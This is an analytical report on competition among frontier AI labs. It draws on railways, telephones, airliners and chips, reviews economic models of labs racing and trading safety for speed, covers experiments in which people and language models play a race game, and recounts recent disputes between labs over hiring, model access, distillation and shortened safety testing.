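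Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, studied a pool of three to five railways that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. The pool's official rate ranged from 12.5 to 40 cents per 100 pounds. They cite an earlier estimate that the pool lapsed into price wars in 82 of 328 weeks, or a quarter of the time. Unexpected changes in the New York grain market seem to have set off these wars, rather than one member's attempt to take more than its share. Since even a few firms that openly agreed on prices still fought over them, there is reason to doubt that three or four AI labs would share a comfortable market.

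Congress banned pooling agreements in 1887, and railways increasingly merged to escape price wars. Another wave of failures followed, and in 1893 alone the courts took over more than 27,000 miles of line with almost $2 billion of capital (Daggett 1908). By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two thirds of the country's mileage (Kshirsagar, *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*). Britain and France had much the same technology, but Britain enforced pooling agreements and France merged its private lines into a national monopoly.

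### The Bell telephone system

Patents gave the Bell company a monopoly of American telephone service until 1894, when independent companies quickly entered the market. *Historical Perspectives on Competition and Interconnection between Local Exchange Companies* (Gabel and Weiman, 1998) found that the average price of Bell's local service fell from over $70 to about $31 by 1910. The number of telephones per person grew by 23.7 percent a year until 1907, compared with 9.7 percent in the last decade of the monopoly. By 1907 the independents had almost half of all telephones.

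Bell at first refused to connect its rivals' customers to its own, so each side had to build a full network and cut prices to fill it. After 1907, Bell's parent company, AT&T, began to buy independents or connect them on its own terms. Gabel and Weiman argue that these agreements divided the market and weakened competition. Prices levelled off and growth dropped to 5.1 percent a year. Links between rival networks, which are meant to protect small firms, may not do so if the largest firm sets the terms.

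In 1913 AT&T avoided an antitrust suit by promising, among other things, to stop buying competitors. History of Computer Communications' *Monopoly Asserted* describes how officials loosened this promise in 1917, letting AT&T buy a competing company if it sold an equal number of telephones to other independents. AT&T's market share reached 83 percent by 1939, according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*. The government regulated the monopoly for decades and broke it up only in 1984.

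Economies of scale don't explain Bell's telephone monopoly well, because local service cost more per customer as an exchange grew. Operators had to connect calls by hand, and the number of possible pairs of callers rose from 4,950 in an exchange with 100 subscribers to 499,500 in one with 1,000. Bell's main advantage was that businesses wanted a single network that reached everyone. AI labs mostly lack this advantage, so the telephone industry is the weakest comparison for AI, even though it came closest to having a single winner.

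### Large passenger aircraft

A new airliner costs billions to develop, but each plane then costs less to build than the one before, as the workers gain experience. *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited* (Irwin and Pavcnik, 2001) cites industry sources who say that each doubling of total output cuts the cost of the next plane by about 20 percent. A maker that has built four times as many planes as its rival can therefore build the next one for 36 percent less. This makes it worthwhile to sell the first planes at a loss, and the leader's lower costs help it win more sales, which lower its costs further.

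Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas both launched three-engine jets in the early 1970s, in a market too small for two such similar planes. Lockheed delivered 248 of its jets and then left civil aviation. McDonnell Douglas kept making airliners until it merged with Boeing in 1997.

Boeing might have had the market for large jets to itself if European governments hadn't supported Airbus, which began in 1970. The governments lent Airbus money that it had to repay only if it made a profit. *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft* (Baldwin and Krugman, 1988) called it "arguable" that only one maker of large jets would exist without state support. The World Trade Organization later found that Airbus had also received over €1 billion in research funding and a similar sum for infrastructure, according to American Compass' *How European bureaucrats built the business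 that beat Boeing*. Europe replied to such complaints by pointing to Boeing's military and space contracts.

Two firms were enough for strong competition in wide-body jets. On Irwin and Pavcnik's simplest estimate, the margin over the cost of building one more plane fell from 36 percent of the price in the early 1970s to 15 percent in the late 1990s, by which time Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas had gone and only Boeing and Airbus remained. These two also seem to have passed part of their subsidies on to airlines through lower prices, since their prices rose by about 3.7 percent after the United States and Europe agreed in 1992 to limit state aid.

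### Leading-edge chips

A factory for the most advanced chips cost about $200 million in 1983 and well over $20 billion in the early 2020s, according to the WTO's *From Fabless to Fabs Everywhere*. That is growth of roughly 12 percent a year. SVMI's *Foundry Wars Begin* counts 18 companies whose factories could make the most advanced chips in 2001. Yole Group's *Capacity geography and the rise of advanced nodes in the semiconductor industry* lists only three companies still competing to make the most advanced processors: TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

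The market for chips grew enormously over the same period, so a growing market doesn't guarantee room for more firms. Sutton's theory fits this industry better than the other three, because chip makers have competed mainly by repeatedly raising their own fixed costs to keep up with each other. ICLE, a research centre that studies competition law, points out that firms must commit their money years in advance, and that a firm that is late with one generation of chips can lose customers for years.

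Governments also invested in chipmakers. Taiwan's government provided nearly half of TSMC's starting capital in 1987, and the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel in 2025, after Intel had fallen behind.

Many companies that stopped making chips still design them. AMD's co-founder said in 1991 that "Real men have fabs", meaning factories, but TSMC now makes AMD's best chips. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) predicts that AI will split into specialised layers in the same way, with only a few companies making the underlying models. That could leave plenty of room for firms that build on those models. But AI labs sell coding tools and assistants that compete with their customers' products, whereas TSMC's customers can trust it with their plans because it doesn't sell chips of its own design.

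### Which features of AI are new

All four industries consolidated, and governments affected who survived in each. The railways had the worst price wars, where rivals sold nearly the same service and couldn't put their assets to another use. Frontier AI shares many of these conditions, but some of its features have only partial precedents.

| Feature of frontier AI | Closest earlier case | Effect on concentration |
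|---|---|---|
| High costs before the first sale | All four industries | Raises it |
| Building ahead of demand | Railways | Raises it when weaker firms fail |
| Experience lowers costs | Aircraft | Raises it until learning runs out |
| The product helps to build its successor | Chips, in part | Raises it if the leader keeps its best model to itself |
| One product serves almost every industry | Electricity | Could go either way |
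| Equipment goes out of date within years | Chip factories, in part | Could go either way |
| Rivals can copy within months | Telephones after 1894, in part | Lowers it |

For decades, engineers have used computers to design better chips, so a product that helps to build its successor isn't wholly new. But a chip maker's rivals could buy the same computers, and people still did most of the thinking. An AI lab can withhold its best model from rivals and may eventually use it to do most of the research.

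Railways carried nearly every kind of goods, and electricity powered nearly every kind of factory. Serving many industries brings economies of scope. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) argues that these are greatest for companies that already own a cloud platform and established software. Serving many industries also enlarges the market, which may leave room for more firms.

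Short-lived equipment should make price wars shorter. Suppose 30 percent of an industry's capacity is surplus, firms stop building, and an equal share of the original capacity wears out each year. The surplus takes 12 years to disappear if the equipment lasts 40 years, as railway track might, but only about 11 months if it lasts three years. However, firms that want to stay in the market have to keep replacing their equipment. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) puts a cluster of 100,000 AI chips at $3 billion to $5 billion, so replacing it every three years would cost at least $1 billion a year. This expense favours companies with steady profits from another business.

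Kshirsagar thinks AI chips last only one to three years. If so, newcomers could gain little from buying used chips cheaply after a crash, because the chips would be nearly worthless. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030*, a 2026 scenario study, suggests that old chips keep their value for longer. It measures the work of running a model roughly, by how much data the chips move through memory. Each petabyte costs a newcomer that buys the latest chips about 17.4 cents in total, but costs a company whose older chips are already paid for only 5.4 cents. Owners of old chips could then undercut newcomers, just as the bankrupt railways could undercut lines that still had debts to pay. Old chips may be good enough to serve ordinary users even if a lab can't train a competitive new model on them, so cheap used chips would help a newcomer more with selling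 existing models than with catching up to the leaders.

Rivals copy AI much faster than they copied earlier products. Airbus delivered its first A300 in 1974, and Boeing delivered the closest competitor, the 767, eight years later. But open-weight AI models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Bell's telephone patents kept competitors out for almost two decades, and AI labs largely lack that kind of protection.

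### A break with the past or an ordinary industry

Kshirsagar argues that AI differs from earlier industries mainly in who receives the gains. Railways charged by weight and distance, so they couldn't take a share of a farmer's better harvest. They also couldn't easily see which crops were most profitable, and they faced high barriers to running farms themselves. Cloud companies and labs can see what their customers build and can sell competing products, which is a real difference. His argument about prices is less convincing. Labs charge mostly by the token, so a bank that earns millions from an answer pays no more for it than a student does. He also credits regulation with much of the railways' restraint, and says it took nearly two decades to become effective. The contrast may therefore be due as much to the law as to the technology.

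*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) predicts the opposite, that AI will end up like the electricity grid, with several suppliers, prices close to cost and most of the benefit going to users. But American electricity didn't become cheap through competition alone. After Samuel Insull's utility empire collapsed in 1932, costing investors over $2 billion, the industry consisted largely of regional monopolies whose prices the states controlled. If AI follows electricity, regulators may have to keep its prices down.

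The four cases suggest that high fixed costs are not enough to produce a single winner. Several railway groups and three advanced chip makers survived despite those costs, and Bell's monopoly depended on network effects and official consent. Aircraft come closest to an exception, because state support may be the only thing that kept Boeing from winning.

Earlier capital-heavy industries are a poor guide to how many AI labs will survive, because their outcomes depended so much on the law. *The Origins of Economic Principles* recounts that analysts called railways "naturally cooperative" while the law encouraged price fixing, and "naturally monopolistic" after a ban on price fixing had led to mergers. The best-known examples are also famous partly because so few firms survived. Car making, which also has high fixed costs, still has more than a dozen large companies.

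We also can't tell from earlier capital-heavy industries whether AI research will give one lab a growing lead. The closest precedent is the learning curve in aircraft manufacturing, and the evidence on it conflicts. Baldwin and Krugman report that industry experts expected learning to continue for as long as a plane was in production. A later study that Irwin and Pavcnik cite found that Lockheed had learned nearly all it could after about 80 planes. But planes can't design their successors, so we can infer little from Lockheed about how soon the gains would run out for a lab whose AI models can design theirs.

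## Why expecting a single winner makes firms race

Nobody knows yet how many AI labs will survive, but the labs must decide now how much to spend and how fast to move. Those decisions depend on what they think winning would be worth. Economists have long modelled such contests, and several recent models add the risk of the race ending in a catastrophe that ruins the winner too.

### A contest for a prize

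In the simplest model, several firms spend money to win a prize, and each firm's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. A firm that spends $2 billion of a $10 billion total has a one in five chance. The economist Gordon Tullock published a model of this type in 1980, and *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses one as its main example of how AI firms might divide their profits.

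Let V be the prize gap. If a firm spends x and its rivals together spend Y, it can expect to make this much more than a loser who spends nothing:

Vx/(x + Y) − x

One more dollar raises the firm's chance of winning by Y/(x + Y)². The firm keeps spending until that extra chance, multiplied by V, is worth only a dollar. If all n firms are alike, Y equals (n − 1)x, and each firm spends

x = V(n − 1)/n²

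The table applies this to three firms that will earn $1,000 billion between them. In one case the winner gets everything, and in the other each loser gets $200 billion.

| | Winner takes all | Winner takes most |
|---|---|---|
| Winner gets | $1,000 billion | $600 billion |
| Each loser gets | nothing | $200 billion |
| Prize gap | $1,000 billion | $400 billion |
| Each firm spends | $222 billion | $89 billion |
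| All three spend | $667 billion | $267 billion |
| Average profit per firm | $111 billion | $244 billion |

The market is worth the same in both cases, but the firms spend two and a half times as much when they expect a single winner. They have to spend the money before they know how the market will turn out, so this expectation can cause an expensive race even if the winner doesn't take everything. Suppose the firms all expect the winner to take everything and spend $222 billion each, but the losers end up getting $200 billion each. The winner makes a profit of $378 billion, and the others lose $22 billion each.

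Total spending also rises with the number of firms, from half the prize gap with two firms to two thirds with three and nine tenths with ten. It is highest when the firms are evenly matched. Two equal firms each spend 25 percent of the prize gap, but if one gets four times as much out of each dollar as the other, each spends 16 percent. The weaker firm spends less because it has little chance of winning, and the stronger one can then spend less too. By this reasoning, the race between AI labs is fierce partly because they are only months apart, and it would ease if one of them pulled far ahead.

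Labs' spending produces better models, which customers can use whichever lab wins, so the formula is too harsh on AI when it treats that spending as pure waste. If a lab can earn a premium for a few months with each new model, it is competing for a series of small prizes as well as a large one, and losing one of them matters less.

### Cutting safety to get ahead

Firms can also get ahead by being less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing.

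A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if another team does. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity" because it measures how much a team minds a rival's victory. For firms that care only about money, e is the difference between the winner's prize and a loser's, divided by the winner's prize. It is 1 when the winner takes all, and two thirds in the example where the winner gets $600 billion and each loser gets $200 billion.

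Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can lose and get (1 − e)s, or it can cut its own safety to just below s − d, win, and get almost s − d. It prefers to lose only if s is no more than d/e, so d/e is the highest safety level the leader can choose and still win. If e is 1, that limit is only 0.2 for a leader who is 0.2 ahead, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. If e is 0.2, the same leader can be completely safe and still win.

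The next table shows the model's results for a winner-take-all race in which each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Safety if nobody knows any team's capability | Average safety if everyone knows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 33% | 25% |
| 5 | 20% | 17% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because the best two are likely to be closer together. A smaller prize gap, e, makes it safer. With three teams, lowering e to two thirds raises safety in the middle column from 33 to 50 percent. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the same model to study a promise by AI developers to share extreme profits, which would reduce e.

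*Racing to the Precipice* also finds that information makes the race more dangerous, a result it calls surprising. Teams that know they are almost level know that a small cut in safety could decide the race, while teams that don't know where they stand can't be sure a cut would help. But each team in this model chooses its safety level only once, so it can't respond to a rival's caution with its own. In models where firms can respond to each other, knowing more about rivals often makes restraint easier.

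### Why firms might race at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows why profit-seeking firms might stay in a race even when the danger outweighs the prize. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed, which raises their chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they would all expect to be better off if nobody built it.

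Suppose, for illustration, that three firms can race and that a catastrophe would cost each of them $300 billion, whether or not it raced. If one firm stays out while the other two race, the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent, so the firm that stays out expects to lose $120 billion. If it joins, the chance rises to 45 percent, but it also has a one-in-three chance of winning $150 billion if there is no catastrophe, so its expected loss falls to about $108 billion. Joining is better than staying out, although all three firms would prefer that there were no race. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

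Splitting the same resources among more firms makes the race more dangerous, because each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Giving every firm more resources always brings AI sooner, but it can raise or lower the danger, depending on whether the market is above the critical size. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that a firm can sometimes make the race safer by committing to go slowly, if its rivals believe it. The model may explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while spending billions on the race, since a firm loses less from a rule that slows everyone than from slowing down alone.

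*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why even the prospect of a catastrophe ten times worse might not slow a race with a large prize for coming first. Firms are usually advised to delay a costly, irreversible investment, and to delay longer the worse a mistake would be. In such a race, however, waiting may simply let a rival take the same gamble. If the rival's system would be just as dangerous, a catastrophe would harm the firm equally whether it went first or second, so only the prize affects its choice.

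This conclusion holds only if a rival will go ahead regardless. If one firm's restraint lowers the total danger, or encourages others to hold back, the size of the catastrophe matters again.

### How much of the speed comes from the contest

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much faster three labs would go if they competed than if they followed a common rule. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to use to make its AI more capable. A larger share shortens this period, which leaves less time to learn how to make AI safe. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future profits of all three.

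Two forces make the labs go faster than they would if they decided together. The first is the contest for the commercial prize, which a lab has a better chance of winning if it arrives earlier. The second is that when one lab speeds up, the extra danger threatens all three labs' profits, but that lab considers only the risk to its own. Gan calls this the hazard externality.

To compare the two forces, Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce danger before a lab will accept the delay. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks. Under a common rule for all three labs, a reduction of 0.25 percent is enough, because the labs lose only by receiving their profits a month later. A lab acting alone counts only a third of the reduction, so it needs 0.75 percent even without a contest. The prospect of losing the prize raises the required reduction by another 7.5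 percentage points, to about 8.3 percent.

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only, no hazard externality | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only, no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 37 months comes from putting the 3.1 percent into Gan's formula for arrival dates.

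The share of the danger due to the contest depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first cuts it to 33 percent, which leaves 39 percent of the gap due to the contest. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger is three times as willing to take risks for any reward, including the prize.

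The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs to the model, not forecasts. Gan takes them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, and then sets the contest's strength so that this is their best choice. Gan therefore attributes to the contest whatever speed the other forces can't explain. The model shows how strong the contest would have to be to produce such a race, but not whether the labs are in one.

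The required strength is modest, giving a lab with a one-year head start 2.5 times its rival's chance of winning. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model on OpenRouter today sells about fifteen times as much as one that is a year behind it. A year's lead may matter less for lasting commercial leadership, which is the prize Gan considers, than for current sales. If the contest were twice as strong as Gan assumes, the labs would put all the compute they could into research, finish in under 15 months and face an 81 percent chance of catastrophe. If it were half as strong, they would take 29 months and the chance would be 49 percent.

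In Gan's model, the contest matters less when the technology is less dangerous. If full speed carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, removing the contest first closes 69 percent of the gap and removing it second closes 20 percent, for an average of 44 percent. If the chance is below about 12 percent, impatience and the hazard externality make the labs go faster than Gan assumed even without a prize to win. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers put the median estimate of the danger at 5 to 10 percent, and at those levels the model doesn't support blaming the contest for the race.

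Gan also varied the number of labs. Two labs would take almost 28 months, with a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, while four would take under 15 months, with an 81 percent chance. The calculation assumes the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on how many labs there are. If each additional lab brings its own danger, the labs may slow down as more enter, but total risk still rose in every case Gan tried with up to five labs.

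One lab can't do much by itself. If one of the three slowed to the pace of the common rule, the other two would cut research only from 50 to 35 percent of their compute. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as the rule would bring. Making every lab spend more on safety also helps much less without a limit on speed. If all three raised safety's share of compute from 5 to 25 percent, they would respond by racing harder, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 54 percent. With a common rule on speed as well, it would be about 4 percent.

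If every lab published its findings immediately, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule without being told to. No lab could get ahead, so there would be no contest. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, so each would bear the full danger of going faster. Labs that published late or kept some work secret would restore part of the contest. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings too.

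The common rule in this model is close to a complete halt. It leaves less than a thousandth of compute for capability research and delays the most advanced AI by more than four years. Gan counts only the labs' own profits at the end of the period, not what customers would lose by waiting or what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe. If the rule could delay AI by no more than a year, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 47 percent.

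### When rivals can hold back

Labs in Gan's model choose one pace and keep it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a steady rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only if at least one firm's technology is ahead of safety research. The firms can race, or they can keep pace with safety research, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

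A firm's profit grows at rate α when its own technology advances at full speed, and shrinks at rate β when its rival's does. In the simplest version of the model, the risk of disaster is a constant λ per year whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety. Two comparisons then determine what happens.

If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) a year. When λ is below this figure, racing is better even for the two firms jointly, and they can't sustain pacing. If one firm slows down while the other races, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α. When λ is above (1 − g)α, the leading firm gains by slowing down even if its rival doesn't, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. When λ is between the two figures, each firm wants to match the other's choice to race or pace.

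Suppose that α is 6 percent, β is 4 percent and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. The firms race if the risk is below 1 percent a year and pace if it is above 3 percent. Between 1 and 3 percent, they could do either. Both would earn more if they both paced, but they may keep racing because each expects the other to.

The width of this middle range is (1 − g)β, so it grows as each firm's progress does more damage to its rival. Firms are therefore more likely to be in a race that both would like to end when the leader takes nearly the whole market. Whether they race then depends as much on what each expects the other to do as on how much it expects to win.

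This result is more hopeful than the one in *Strategic Preemption*, because a large enough danger stops the race. The leading firm creates the danger in this model, so it can reduce it by slowing down. But the race stops only if the firms recognise the danger. In this example, two labs that believe the risk is 0.5 percent a year will race even if the true figure is 5 percent.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. Suppose each firm can see only the technology its rival has released, and firms release their technology after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly races during a delay of L years gains a lead of (1 − g)L before anyone notices. With safety advancing at half speed, a six-month delay gives it a lead worth three months of full-speed work. When risk is high, pacing can survive any delay. When risk is in the middle range, pacing may survive only if the delay is short enough. When risk is low,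 firms won't pace even if they see everything immediately. This is a real problem because AI labs often keep their best models for internal use. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could help by tracking labs' unreleased models.

*Racing to Ruin*, which Fudenberg and Koh wrote two months earlier, considers firms that can't start again once they have stopped. When both firms are rational and see each other's decisions immediately, they stop by the time the risk outweighs the profit a firm would gain by advancing alone. If news of a rival's decision arrives slowly, they may race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stops has to wait too long for its rival to follow.

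Trust also matters, since a firm might fear that its rival will never stop. In a version of the model where both firms would already prefer to stop together, they race until disaster if they have too little trust. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race to the end, depending on what each expects. Better information can at first make things worse at this level of trust. A firm that will quickly learn of its rival's decision can wait for the rival to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping becomes safe only when firms learn of each other's decisions fast enough.

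### When customers pay for safety

Competition can also make firms more careful, because customers avoid products that harm them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a lab that sells access to its AI to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency pays for the mistake. An agency that makes its chatbot more reliable therefore has lower costs and can take business from the others.

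In an example based on Tsoy's equations, two agencies each make a profit of $40 million a year. One makes its chatbot safer, which cuts its cost per sale by a fifth. Its profit rises to $64 million and its rival's falls to $35 million, so it gains $24 million while the two together gain only $19 million. Because part of its gain comes at its rival's expense, it would be willing to spend more on safety than is best for the industry's total profit. Labs overspend on speed for the same reason.

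The lab that makes the model may still spend too little on safety. Its safety work benefits every agency, but it has to bargain with them over fees and recovers only part of that benefit. So even when competition makes the agencies careful, it may not make the lab careful.

Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, not catastrophes. Customers can punish a supplier only if they notice the harm, suffer from it themselves and can still switch to another. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares AI with medicines, where doctors and patients strongly prefer products with a proven record, regulators require long tests, and companies are liable for harm. Most AI products don't face comparable checks, and customers struggle to judge how safe a model is. Competition should therefore reduce wrong answers and embarrassing chatbots more than dangers that fall on everyone, so a lab could be very careful about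 everyday errors and still race ahead despite the wider dangers.

### People and language models in a race game

These models assume that firms calculate their best strategy. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They paired participants, and in each round both players chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward 1 step, and unsafe development 1.5 steps. The unsafe choice also paid more in every round, whatever the other player did. From the fifth round on, each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

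The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. A winner who had chosen unsafe development in every round then had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing everything, depending on the group. The chance was proportionally lower for winners who had chosen it in fewer rounds.

Two players who always chose safe development could expect about 59 points each in a game of average length (nine rounds). If both always chose unsafe development and the maximum risk was 90 percent, they could expect about 7 each. But a player who chose unsafe development once, against a rival who never did, could expect about 99 points, because that player would face a 10 percent risk of losing everything and would otherwise take the whole prize. Because being slightly ahead was worth so much, it was hard for both players to keep choosing safe development.

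Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference in how careful people were when the maximum risk was 90 percent rather than 60 percent, although they had predicted more care at the higher risk. People's general attitude to risk, which the researchers measured separately, did not predict how they played either.

Players did seem to respond to how the race was going. In later analyses of 338 participants, a rival's unsafe choice in one round nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafe development in the next. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so a new experiment would have to confirm them. If the first pattern holds, it suggests that one reckless lab could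 make the others reckless too.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. Two Claude models did so 22 and 33 percent of the time, two small OpenAI models 17 and 54 percent, and three Gemini models between 73 and 83 percent. Most of the models played in a narrow range of ways, though the OpenAI model at 54 percent varied more. People used all eleven common patterns of play the researchers identified.

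Pham and colleagues tested one small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, on its comprehension of the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but could work out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Its choices also changed when the researchers used a different story to describe the same game. They didn't give the other models the same full test, so some of their choices may also reflect the wording more than the strategy. The results therefore don't show that some of these models are more responsible than others. In games with three to five players, adding competitors had no consistent effect.

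Neither experiment tested whether a larger prize gap makes players more reckless, because the prize was the same in every game. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier experiments on other kinds of contest, in which people often took greater risks when more of the reward went to the winner. Those participants played for small sums and, unlike the people who run AI labs, did not have to answer to customers, regulators or employees.

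## How AI firms have competed in practice

AI labs sometimes fight and cooperate in the same month. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, and the two companies published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models. Many of the most damaging claims about a lab come from its competitors, so it matters which ones the lab has confirmed.

### Staff, chips and memory

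Meta ran the most expensive hiring campaign. In June 2025, after a disappointing release of its Llama models, it paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of its AI work. Altman claimed that Meta had offered OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that only a few candidates for senior posts received such offers. The New York Times reported a package of about $250 million over four years for one 24-year-old researcher.

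Firms could pay this much even if they didn't expect a single winner. The package comes to $62.5 million a year, less than 0.05 percent of Meta's planned capital spending for 2026. If the researcher helped Meta get 0.1 percent more out of that spending, the gain would be about $145 million. Rosen's argument about singers applies here, because a small improvement is worth a lot when it applies to a vast number of chips.

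Labs also reserve hardware long before they need it. In October 2025 OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix, two of the largest makers of memory chips, for up to 900,000 silicon wafers a month, which press estimates put at around 40 percent of world production. An order that size would leave less for rivals, but letters of intent are not firm orders, and nobody has shown that OpenAI wanted the memory for anything except its own data centres. Other firms have sold scarce compute to their competitors. Musk's SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic that xAI could have used, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to deprive rivals of compute.

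### Prices and access to models

In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month subscription because people used it more than expected. That July, Anthropic reported that one customer on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of Claude. Anthropic introduced weekly limits, whereas a firm trying to ruin its rivals with low prices would have welcomed the extra use. Both firms seem to have mispriced their flat fees. OpenAI's price cuts in 2026 are harder to judge, because its losses include research spending and so don't show whether it sold below its running costs.

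Anthropic has been more willing than most AI firms to refuse customers. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI would buy the coding company Windsurf for $3 billion, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and that Anthropic was short of compute. OpenAI's deal collapsed in July. Google then paid $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive and some of its researchers.

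In August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude and accused OpenAI's engineers of breaking its terms, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was standard practice. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarks and safety tests.

A month later Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership, citing national security. One of its executives told the Financial Times that this would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic gave up substantial sales in this case, whereas its other refusals hurt a competitor at little cost to itself.

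### Accusations of copying

The most detailed accusation of distillation came in February 2026, when Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax allegedly accounted for over 13 million of them. Anthropic also claimed that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic is well placed to count requests to its own models. But outsiders can't check whether it linked the accounts to the right companies, and Anthropic used the episode to argue for stricter controls on chip exports to China.

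Trade-secret claims are also hard to prove. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI engineers to obtain source code and other secrets. OpenAI did hire the engineers, but hiring a rival's staff is legal. A federal judge dismissed the complaint in February 2026, finding that xAI had described misconduct by departing employees but had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged it or used what they took. She allowed xAI to file a revised complaint.

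### Shorter tests and escape clauses

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check its o3 model for dangers, compared with six months for GPT-4. The newspaper's sources blamed competition for the shorter testing time. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. But one person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were found only after two months. Automation speeds up existing tests but helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to look for.

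Some labs' safety policies also take competitors' behavior into account. OpenAI's April 2025 policy lets it adjust its requirements if another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy had a similar provision in 2024, on the grounds that Anthropic would add little to a danger a rival had already created. Although each lab may add little on its own, the increases accumulate, so five labs that each add a tenth of the original danger would together raise it by half.

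In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Kaplan as saying it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training while competitors pressed ahead. The company called the change a pragmatic response to new political and competitive conditions and denied that it had given in to market pressure. It now promises to be more open and to at least match its rivals' safety efforts. According to Time, it also promised to delay development if it led the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

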